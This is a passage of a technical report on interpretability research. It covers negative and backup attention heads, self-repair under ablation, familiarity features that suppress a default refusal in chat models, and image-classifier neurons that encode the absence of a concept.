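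Merullo and colleagues found the same arrangement in GPT-2 Medium. In their task with coloured objects, by contrast, the heads that copy the answer receive a positive signal from three "content gatherer" heads, which attend mainly to the object's name and the word "color" in the question. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the rate expected from choosing randomly among the three colours. Blocking three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

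GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are active on the coloured-objects task too, but they attend to all three colours without favouring the wrong ones, so they inhibit the right answer as well. Replacing what they send to the copying heads improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%. Inhibiting attention is double prevention of the kind seen in the names task only if it mostly reduces attention to the wrong candidates.

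### One negative head acting on another

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 both lower the score of a word that the stream already predicts. Because head 10.7 comes first, it leaves head 11.10 with a weaker prediction to suppress:

head 10.7 ⊣ suppression by head 11.10 ⊣ the logit of "love"

Head 10.7 therefore lowers this logit directly, but slightly offsets that effect by reducing how much head 11.10 lowers it.

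In a made-up case, the stream gives "love" a logit of 4, and each head removes a quarter of the logit it receives. The table compares the intact model with two interventions.

| | Head 10.7 writes | Head 11.10 writes | Final logit of "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −1 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Head 10.7 ablated | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Only the connection between the heads cut | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Head 10.7 contributes −1 to the logit for "love", but ablating it raises the logit by only 0.75 because head 11.10 then suppresses "love" more. If the researcher cuts only the connection from head 10.7 to head 11.10, head 11.10 responds as though head 10.7 had written nothing, and the two heads together suppress "love" too much. The logit is then 2 instead of 2.25, and the difference is the effect of the double prevention.

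McDougall and colleagues looked for this excess suppression on ordinary web text. They ablated what head 10.7 sends to later components while keeping its direct contribution to the output. They then repeated the ablation but left the connection to head 11.10 in place. The loss rose about twice as much in the first ablation as in the second, so the connection to head 11.10 can account for up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on the loss.

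However, the KL divergence from the original model barely differed between the two ablations, which surprised the researchers. The loss depends only on the prediction for the token that actually comes next. Keeping the connection brought the loss closer to its original value but did not bring the output as a whole much closer to the original.

One possible explanation is that the connection matters mostly when the next token is one the model considered unlikely. McDougall and colleagues note elsewhere that changing such a token's logit alters the loss but hardly alters the KL divergence, though they did not test whether that happened here. Double prevention predicts the loss result, but the KL result leaves it unclear how much head 11.10's suppression changed. The effect is secondary in any case, since most of head 10.7's influence on the loss goes directly to the output.

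The same two heads are also an example of preemption if the effect is the low score of "love". Head 10.7 lowers that score and, in doing so, suppresses another head that would otherwise have lowered it. Head 10.7 is a double preventer only if the effect is that "love" keeps some of its score.

### Why removing the Name Movers costs so little

A model is said to self-repair when later components make up for one that a researcher has ablated, as head 11.10 does for head 10.7. Wang and colleagues found a much larger case when they knocked out all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed to be the main source of the right answer.

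The researchers then repeated their path patching on the damaged model. The negative heads lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it. Other heads that had previously contributed little were now the main contributors. The researchers chose eight of these and called them Backup Name Movers.

When a head is removed, weaker suppression by another head can have the same effect on the output as a backup head taking over. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a negative head, triggered by the resulting prediction, subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Removing the first head also removes the negative head's trigger, so both contributions disappear. The logit falls from 2 to 0, a smaller drop than the 3 that the first head contributed.

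Now suppose that instead of a negative head, there is a backup head that writes nothing while the first head is working and adds 1 when the first head is removed. Removing the first head lowers the total by 2, as before.

| The other head | Intact model | First head removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head that loses its trigger | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 |
| Backup head that takes over | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |

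In both cases the first head has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 2, so a researcher can only distinguish the two kinds of self-repair by looking at what the other head was doing before the ablation. The negative head was already opposing "Mary" in the intact model and stopped after the ablation. The backup head had been prevented from acting, which makes its case one of preemption, and preemption causes difficulties for some theories of causation.

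McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the repair. They took the change in each component's contribution to the logit difference when the Name Movers were ablated, and divided it by the sum of these changes over all later components. A negative head that goes from −1 to 0 therefore counts as much as a backup head that goes from 0 to 1. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the repair.

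To check that these two heads had lost the input that triggers them, the researchers replaced the Name Movers' input to both heads with values from a sentence with unrelated names. Normally both heads attend much more to "Mary" than to the first "John", but after the replacement the difference was only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads had therefore been attending to "Mary" because the Name Movers were predicting her name.

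The backup heads respond to the Name Movers in the opposite way from the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues combined the weights that determine what a Name Mover writes with the weights that determine where later heads attend. Across 141 names in GPT-2's vocabulary, they calculated which names a later head would attend to most after a Name Mover had copied one of them. Negative heads tended to attend more to the copied name than to the others, and backup heads less. Ablating the Name Movers therefore lets the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while the negative heads attend to it less.

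It is unclear what the backup heads respond to. When the researchers removed the part of the Name Movers' output that lies along the output direction for "Mary", most of the backup heads changed little, so something else that the Name Movers write must be suppressing them. The negative heads do respond to the output direction, but it accounts for only part of their response.

The eight "backup" heads are also less uniform and specialised than their name suggests. Four behave much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Wang and colleagues describe their cut-off for including a head as arbitrary.

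Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. The backup heads also began to copy names when given the stream that the Name Movers normally read. These heads can evidently copy names by themselves, but on Wang and colleagues' sentences the earlier heads do so first.

A backup that is inactive in the intact model is hard to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small other than the Name Movers in two ways, and measured how well each ranking picked out the eight known backups. It used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the heads by their importance in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.60, while ranking them by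 how much their importance grew after the Name Movers were ablated gave 0.94.

### Self-repair in other models

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport a player was known for. They found both kinds of repair. A later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation, which they call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the model's top-scoring token, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more to the repair when early layers were ablated, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from the MLPs lowering the score less.

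Chinchilla showed self-repair even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors models that can cope with missing parts. This counts against Wang and colleagues' earlier suggestion that self-repair came from dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would also favor models with backups. Without some explanation like this, self-repair looks wasteful, because no one ablates a model's layers in normal use.

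Rushing and Nanda suggest that apparent self-repair may be a result of the model's ordinary computation. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream's prediction of the next token to reduce the remaining error. Several heads could perform the same task, and the first to perform it would also write a signal that the task is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, and a later head would then perform the task.

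Head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium provides some support for this hypothesis, since it contributes less when the researchers add its own output to its input. But they also observed informally that induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, so the hypothesis can't apply to everything a model does.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the related argument that apparent repair reflects how components already oppose each other in the intact model. On the names task, the seven heads that followed its proposed law were all counterweights, meaning they pushed against the answer before any ablation. This account fits negative heads well, since they stop pushing when there is less to push against. It fits less easily with backup heads that helped slightly or not at all before the ablation and helped more afterward.

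Self-repair can also come from the LayerNorm step just before the output, without suppression or a backup. This step divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If a head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 15, and removing it increases the remaining contributions by 2%, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79. It therefore falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5.

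Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider the figure rough. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, resample ablation reduced the divisor 90.66% of the time and zero ablation did so every time. A gap between direct and total effects therefore does not by itself show that the model contains an inhibitor or a backup. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

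Their measurements on ordinary text are also much less tidy than the results on the names task. They ablated single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and in other models, sometimes with smaller samples. On average, self-repair partly offset the loss of many late heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

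Part of the repair came from a small number of neurons in the last MLP that had been lowering the token's score and then lowered it less. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, but which neuron was most important often changed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. In GPT-2 Small's names task, by contrast, the same two negative heads supply a large part of the repair across sentences.

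More recent models may contain a broader kind of opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions in five of the seven model families examined, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. This happened on nearly all tokens without any ablation, and most of the opposition appears to come from the MLPs.

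To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues varied how much of the earlier layer's output reached the next layer in Llama 3.1 8B. As this amount increased, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction, and the relationship was roughly linear. When they removed the earlier output completely, the next layer in some cases wrote in the same direction as the missing output. A layer can therefore both stop suppressing something and start supplying it, although the researchers caution that such extreme interventions put the model in states that don't normally occur.

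The next layer cancels the earlier layer's output almost completely along some directions and adds about half as much again along others. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For instance, at the end of the number "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. If the wrong features would otherwise have suppressed the right answer, removing them would be double prevention. The researchers did not test this proposal.

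They found no such systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2's negative heads can therefore exist without this opposition, and self-repair in a model such as Llama 3 does not have to come from a few heads like 10.7.

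## A default "can't answer" response that familiar names switch off

Head 10.7 lowers the score of one word at a time, but in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, inhibition can determine whether the model answers a question at all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has features for declining to answer that are active by default. Other features, active on familiar names, suppress them.

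### The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers tested the model with a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". Guessing a sport is reasonable here, because a sentence like this in training text usually goes on to name one. When the researchers asked in chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Anthropic's fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, discourages guesses like "Pickleball".

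To trace the difference, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. They drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly the active features raise or lower one another and the output on a given prompt. On the Batkin question, sports features raise the scores of sports, but "can't answer" features more strongly raise the score of "I", the first word of "I apologize". The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on chat prompts in general, so the researchers describe them as on by default. "Unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of the name, activate the "can't answer" features further.

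Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are now weak or inactive. The graph shows "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibiting them, and features specific to Michael Jordan activating those two groups:

known-answer and known-entity features (A) ⊣ "can't answer" features (B) ⊣ "Basketball" (C)

The first link is a negative connection between features. The second works at least partly through softmax, where a higher probability for "I" or "Basketball" leaves less for the other. The model computes each feature only once per position, so on the Jordan prompt the "can't answer" features never reach the level they have on the Batkin prompt, instead of reaching it and then dropping. In Skow's terms this is blocking, although "switching off" suggests interrupting.

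Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing the features in the original model. They also asked the model for the title of a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study.

| Question | Features changed | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | none | an apology |
| Batkin's sport | known-answer and known-entity raised | a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
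| Jordan's sport | none | "Basketball" |
| Jordan's sport | known-answer lowered | sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | unknown-name raised | no refusal |
| Batson's paper | none | an apology |
| Batson's paper | known-answer raised | a made-up answer |
| Karpathy's paper | none | a paper he did not write |
| Karpathy's paper | known-answer and known-entity strongly lowered | eventually a refusal |

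Most of these results fit the circuit. Raising the known-answer features on the Batson prompt also weakened the "can't answer" features, and larger increases had a stronger effect. The failure to induce a refusal on the Jordan prompt is harder to interpret. The known-answer features were presumably still active there and may have suppressed the "can't answer" features, or the unknown-name features may have less influence than the graph suggests.

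The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so only effects on features after that layer can differ from the direct effects in the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

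### Recognising the name without having the fact

The Karpathy question suggests how this circuit could produce a hallucination, a confident but false answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. On this account, the familiar name prevents the refusal even though the model cannot retrieve a correct title, so the model gives a plausible one. Preventing the refusal allows the model to answer, but the rest of the network determines whether the answer is correct.

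*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model was hard to train to refuse when its false answers drew on what it had learned about the subject, which fits this account. After training on 1,000 examples of refusing where its false answers did not draw on such knowledge, the model refused in only 28% of cases where they did. Training directly on cases where they did raised this to only 33% on new examples. The study attributes the difficulty to these cases having very varied internal representations, which make a consistent pattern hard to learn. It does not identify features that inhibit refusal.

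But familiarity alone predicts errors poorly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists and found that they hallucinated less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, the hallucination rate was 17.40% in those cases and 34.19% in the others. The paper instead attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a scientist's link to an institution or an award. This is evidence against the idea that models simply prefer famous names, but weaker evidence against the account of the Karpathy error. A model has usually also learned more facts about famous people, so that account predicts errors mainly where a name is much more familiar than the fact in question.

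A hallucination can also occur because the features or components that favour refusal are active but too weak. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. They compared the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer with the highest among tokens that begin an abstention. On average, the answer logit was higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining.

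When Nguyen and colleagues moderately amplified the abstaining components, wrongly answered questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongly refused questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme amplification did not eliminate the wrong answers. This failure differs from the one in the Karpathy case, where something suppresses the refusal features. Both may occur, since the unanswerable questions did not test familiar names. The two groups of components are also less distinct than they sound. Ablating those that favoured answering turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers, but only 3.4% of answers into abstentions.

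### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had found features for known and unknown names in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. The names were those of basketball players, films, cities and songs. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

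To find features that detect known names, they took the share of known names on which each feature was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. They did the reverse for features that detect unknown names. They then selected the features with the highest minimum score across the four groups. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

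To steer the model, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the residual stream x:

new x = x + α · d

The researchers did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the question, with α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the stream vector. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate to close to 100% in all four groups. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

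These results give good evidence that the unknown-name direction promotes refusal, but much weaker evidence that known-name features prevent it. If known-name features strongly prevented refusal, raising them should have reduced refusals about as much as removing the unknown-name direction did.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features using autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet been fine-tuned to decline questions. The feature directions still changed refusals in the fine-tuned chat model, so fine-tuning seems to have connected refusal to features that already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In a related model, Gemma 2B, the researchers also found a feature associated with uncertainty that separated correct answers from errors with an AUC of 0.73. Information about a likely error can therefore be present even when the model does not refuse.

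### Models with a different default, or none

The closest later replication, Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), used Polish athletes and Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka took the average activation on well-known names, subtracted the average on obscure and invented names, and used the difference as a familiarity direction. Pushing activations for well-known names towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals from 24% to 100%. Pushing activations for the other names towards "familiar" lowered refusals from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. Random directions of the same size produced no refusals and often ruined the text.

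These effects are larger than the effect of the known-name feature in Gemma 2, but moving along the direction towards "familiar" both adds whatever is typical of well-known names and removes whatever is typical of unfamiliar ones. It could therefore reduce refusals without any known-name feature inhibiting anything. Brzezinka also applied the change throughout the reply, and notes that further evidence is needed to show that the model's natural familiarity signal contributes to its refusals.

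Many models have no default "can't answer" response for familiar names to inhibit. The largest models that Brzezinka tested from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families never refused in 1,600 answers each, even though a classifier could use their activations to separate real names from invented ones, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A network can therefore contain information about whether a name is familiar even when it has no refusal for that information to prevent. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about cities.

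Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 were about matters after its training data ended. A feature associated with the opening words of a refusal was active on every refusal, but a search of 32,768 features found none that similarly marked false answers. The search covered one set of features at one layer, so it could have missed such a marker elsewhere. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma, because it refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, and suggests that fine-tuning determines the default.

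Kazei also pushed the model away from refusal on 30 questions it had refused. It gave false answers to 77% of them, which is unsurprising because it had never read about the events in question. When Kazei pushed the model strongly towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered correctly, every reply began with refusal wording, but 53% still went on to give the right answer. The second link of the chain therefore often fails in this model, because it can start a refusal and still answer.

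In some cases, a model does seem to have an answer when it declines to give one. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to a prompt made models abstain more. In versions of Olmo-3-7B, the middle layers still carried the correct answer, but later layers overrode it. A similar mechanism may exist outside factual questions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes "gate" features, linked to negative replies, that weaken when researchers insert a concept into a model's activations. The replies then become more assertive, though the study offers the connection only as a hypothesis.

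### Silencing the default or promoting the answer

The known-answer features for a familiar name could make an answer more likely by suppressing the refusal, by promoting the answer directly, or both. Suppose only two tokens compete, "I" with a logit of 6 and "Basketball" with a logit of 4. The probability of "Basketball" is then 0.12. If the features lower the logit of "I" to 1 and do nothing else, that probability rises to 0.95. If they also add 1 to the logit of "Basketball", it rises to 0.98. The model answers "Basketball" in both cases, so the change in its reply doesn't show whether the features also promote the answer directly.

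A researcher could test for a direct contribution by holding the "can't answer" features at their original level while raising the known-answer features. The probability would stay at 0.12 if there were no direct contribution and rise to 0.27 if there were one. A fuller test would run all four combinations of the two interventions, with each one either applied or not.

Raising the known-answer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku made it name random sports on the Batkin prompt, which suggests that these features don't carry a particular answer. Double prevention would predict such a guess, but the features might also make short, direct answers more likely in general. On the Jordan prompt, "Basketball" must depend on what the model has stored about Jordan. The features specific to his name can therefore both supply the fact and activate the features that suppress the refusal.

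Experiments on Gemma 2 give direct evidence of a second route. Heads 18.5 and 20.3 of Gemma 2 2B fetch facts from the position of a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the known-name direction increased attention to the name, while adding the unknown-name direction reduced it, even for a known name. Known-name features can therefore help the model retrieve a fact as well as affect whether it refuses, and unknown-name features can hinder an answer by reducing attention to the name from which the fact is fetched.

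Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs could not have shown this route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they keep the model's attention weights fixed. The Haiku experiments are reasonable evidence that double prevention contributes to the answer, whether or not silencing a default counts as causing the answer. They don't rule out other ways in which a familiar name helps, and the Gemma 2 results make it likely that there are some, at least in that model.

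## Neurons that respond to what is missing from the input

The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active by default and weaken when a question contains a familiar name. Image classifiers contain units that behave in a similar way, staying active until a particular pattern appears in the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of an input x, if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation:

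activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without the concept)

A concept here is any family of input patterns that have the same effect on the neuron, such as pictures of dog snouts. The context matters because the same pattern can have opposite effects in different parts of the input. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, describe a car detector that earlier researchers found in the image classifier InceptionV1. Windows near the top and wheels near the bottom excite it, while wheels near the top and windows near the bottom inhibit it. The detector therefore encodes the presence of windows near the top and their absence near the bottom.

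In this report's terms, the concept prevents some of the neuron's activity. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of a concept can cause that activity, but the definition requires only comparing the activity with and without the concept.

### A negative weight and a positive source

A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs only a negative weight from a unit in the previous layer that detects the concept, and a source of positive input, so that there is activity for the concept to suppress. Hesse and colleagues list three possible sources: another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant.

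Their first example is the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how insects see motion. In the fruit fly, rightward motion excites certain neurons and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition helps the fly to tell a predator from something that is merely moving right. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand to do the same with two consecutive video frames. If R and L are the amounts of rightward and leftward motion, its two outputs are

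first output = R − L

second output = 0.5R + 0.5L

When R is 1 and L is 0, the outputs are 1 and 0.5. When R and L are both 1, the outputs are 0 and 1. The first output encodes the presence of rightward motion and the absence of leftward motion.

Training can produce the same arrangement. The researchers generated 20,000 small images, each with 8 to 12 red, blue or mixed pixels, and added one green pixel to half of them. They trained a two-layer network to tell the two groups apart. The output for "no green pixel" acquired a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. This output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and −0.11 after the researchers added one. Networks this small did not always train successfully, so the researchers report the best of five runs. The experiment doesn't establish how often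 larger networks learn this arrangement.

### Why the usual explanations miss it

Attribution methods divide a network's output among the pixels of the input. One common method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline b, here a black image, and gives each pixel value i the attribution

(x_i − b_i) × (average slope of the output with respect to x_i on the way from b to x)

In an image without a green pixel, every green value is 0. The baseline value is also 0, so the first factor is 0 and green gets no attribution, however much a green pixel would have lowered the output. The explanation highlights only the red and blue pixels. In a photograph the arithmetic is less clean, but a snout that isn't in the picture still has no pixels to highlight. (The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku have a related limit, because they list only active features.)

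Feature visualisation searches for the input that activates a neuron most. Anything that inhibits the neuron lowers its activation, so the search avoids the concept whose absence the neuron encodes. For the first output of the motion network, the most activating patch shows rightward motion but does not show that leftward motion also affects the output.

A third kind of explanation swaps patches between two images until the prediction changes. On the green-pixel network, this correctly identifies the green pixel, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on the pixel's presence for one class, its absence for the other, or both.

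Hesse and colleagues propose two changes. The first, non-target attribution, computes the attribution for a class on images from other classes, because those images may contain the concept that the class excludes. On an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a strongly negative attribution for "no green pixel". The second runs feature visualisation in reverse, searching for the input that gives the neuron its lowest value. For the motion network, this finds leftward motion. The researchers acknowledge that neither computation is new. Their contribution is to interpret the results as features whose absence the neuron encodes.

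Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 classes, the researchers therefore used only a few images per channel, the ones containing the patches that activated the channel least. Negative attribution averaged 178.25 on these images, compared with 112.44 on random ones. The average on random images is high enough to show that negative attribution alone is weak evidence. Some of it is noise, and some may come from inhibiting features that the random images happen to contain.

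### ReLU and images that excite and inhibit at once

A search for the image that gives a neuron its lowest value may find one unrelated to what the neuron must reject. Many vision networks apply the ReLU function, max(z, 0), to the weighted sum z that a neuron receives. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that ReLU treats positive and negative values of z unequally. If z rises from 2 to 5, the neuron's output rises by 3, but if z falls from −2 to −5, the output stays at 0. Training therefore puts little pressure on z to be very negative rather than slightly negative.

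People also have trouble making sense of the lowest-scoring images. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six images that strongly excited a feature of InceptionV1, then asked them to choose, from nine other images, one that excited the feature and one that inhibited it. Participants were good at identifying the exciting image in all three layers tested. They identified the inhibiting image significantly more often in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the inhibiting image tends to be a kind of opposite of the exciting one (black above orange instead of orange above black), while in the other two layers the pairing looks arbitrary.

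Hamblin and colleagues suggest studying maximally tense images, which strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. A banana detector, for example, should not respond to a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved. If the bill's colour and shape excite the detector, something else about the duck has to inhibit it through negative weights. Without them, the detector would respond to ducks.

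To find such images, the researchers multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the slope of the feature with respect to that activation. They add up the positive products to get E⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to get E⁻. The feature's value is then approximately

E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose that a duck produces excitation of 6 and inhibition of 6.5, and a blank wall produces excitation of 0.1 and inhibition of 0.6. The pre-activation is −0.5 in both cases, so the detector outputs 0 after ReLU. Without the inhibition, it would output 6 for the duck but only 0.1 for the wall. The duck is therefore a case of prevention, while for the wall there is almost no response to prevent.

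The researchers applied this to a unit in InceptionV1 that detects curves. Some of its tense images are easy to understand because a curve at the preferred angle appears in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In other images, the excitation and inhibition come from the same spot, and it is much less clear what inhibits the unit.

Some of this tension may come from superposition rather than from look-alikes. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by letting features share units. An unrelated feature then slightly excites a unit, and negative weights cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent numbers. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images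 tended to produce large attributions for many different features, as superposition would predict. The tension in an image of a duck may therefore come from the network cancelling interference between features that share units, and not from the banana detector having learned to exclude ducks.

ReLU also hides inhibition that occurs through later weights. A ReLU unit's output is never negative, but Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that a very active unit can still lower the network's output. In early layers of ResNet-50, channels that strongly raised the top class's score at some image positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. This tendency weakened in later layers. Liu and colleagues found a neuron in a digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but barely changed the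 score for "3". They measured all 16,384 paths from the neuron through the next two layers to the output and found that strong positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled.

These points about ReLU don't carry over directly to most current language models, which use smooth functions such as SiLU, z/(1 + e^−z), so a negative z gives a small negative output instead of 0. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) chose neurons whose values had an unusual distribution, about 1% of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B and two similar models. When they set only the negative values of z in these neurons to zero, accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply. Doing the same to 40% of Llama's other neurons harmed its general text prediction about as much but left its grammar largely intact. Negative values can therefore carry information that the model needs.

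With SiLU, "lower activation" also becomes ambiguous. If adding a concept moves z from −1 to −4, the output rises from −0.27 to −0.07, so the neuron encodes the concept's absence when measured before the function and its presence when measured after. Many language models also multiply the result by a second weighted sum, which can have either sign. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains, such a neuron can be strongly negative, in which case it subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. A fall from 0 to −5 would then mean that the neuron has a larger effect, in the direction opposite to its output vector. Hesse and colleagues mention a similar problem for functions symmetric around zero, and their experiments are all on images.

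### Inserting inhibiting patches into photographs

To look for encoded absences in full-sized image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues found the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in the last layer of three networks. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph. Some patches were random, to control for the effect of covering part of the photograph and adding an unnatural edge. Others were among the eight that activated the channel least. The table shows the average activation over all channels and photographs.

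| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the activation by 10% and a least activating patch lowered it by 68%. This result partly answers the objection about minimising, because the patches were pasted into photographs that strongly excited the channel, so there was plenty of activity to suppress. Larger patches suppressed more. The effect was weaker in the middle blocks of ResNet-50, where in one case the activation fell from 0.47 to 0.45 with a random patch and to 0.38 with a least activating one.

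The result for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is less convincing. A random patch accounts for 0.04 of the total fall of 0.10. The researchers also had to use a different measure, the lowest value at any position, because the position the model uses for classification hardly responded to the patches. This measure selects the position where suppression is strongest.

An earlier method describes neurons with logical formulas that can include NOT. The researchers tested patches showing the concepts that these formulas negated. In VGG19, these patches averaged 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels. So a neuron can be inactive wherever a concept appears even though the concept doesn't inhibit it.

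Least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absence is a systematic property of these models. But they selected the patches that activated each channel least, so some suppression was to be expected. We also learn little about what any one channel does from a test that almost every channel passes.

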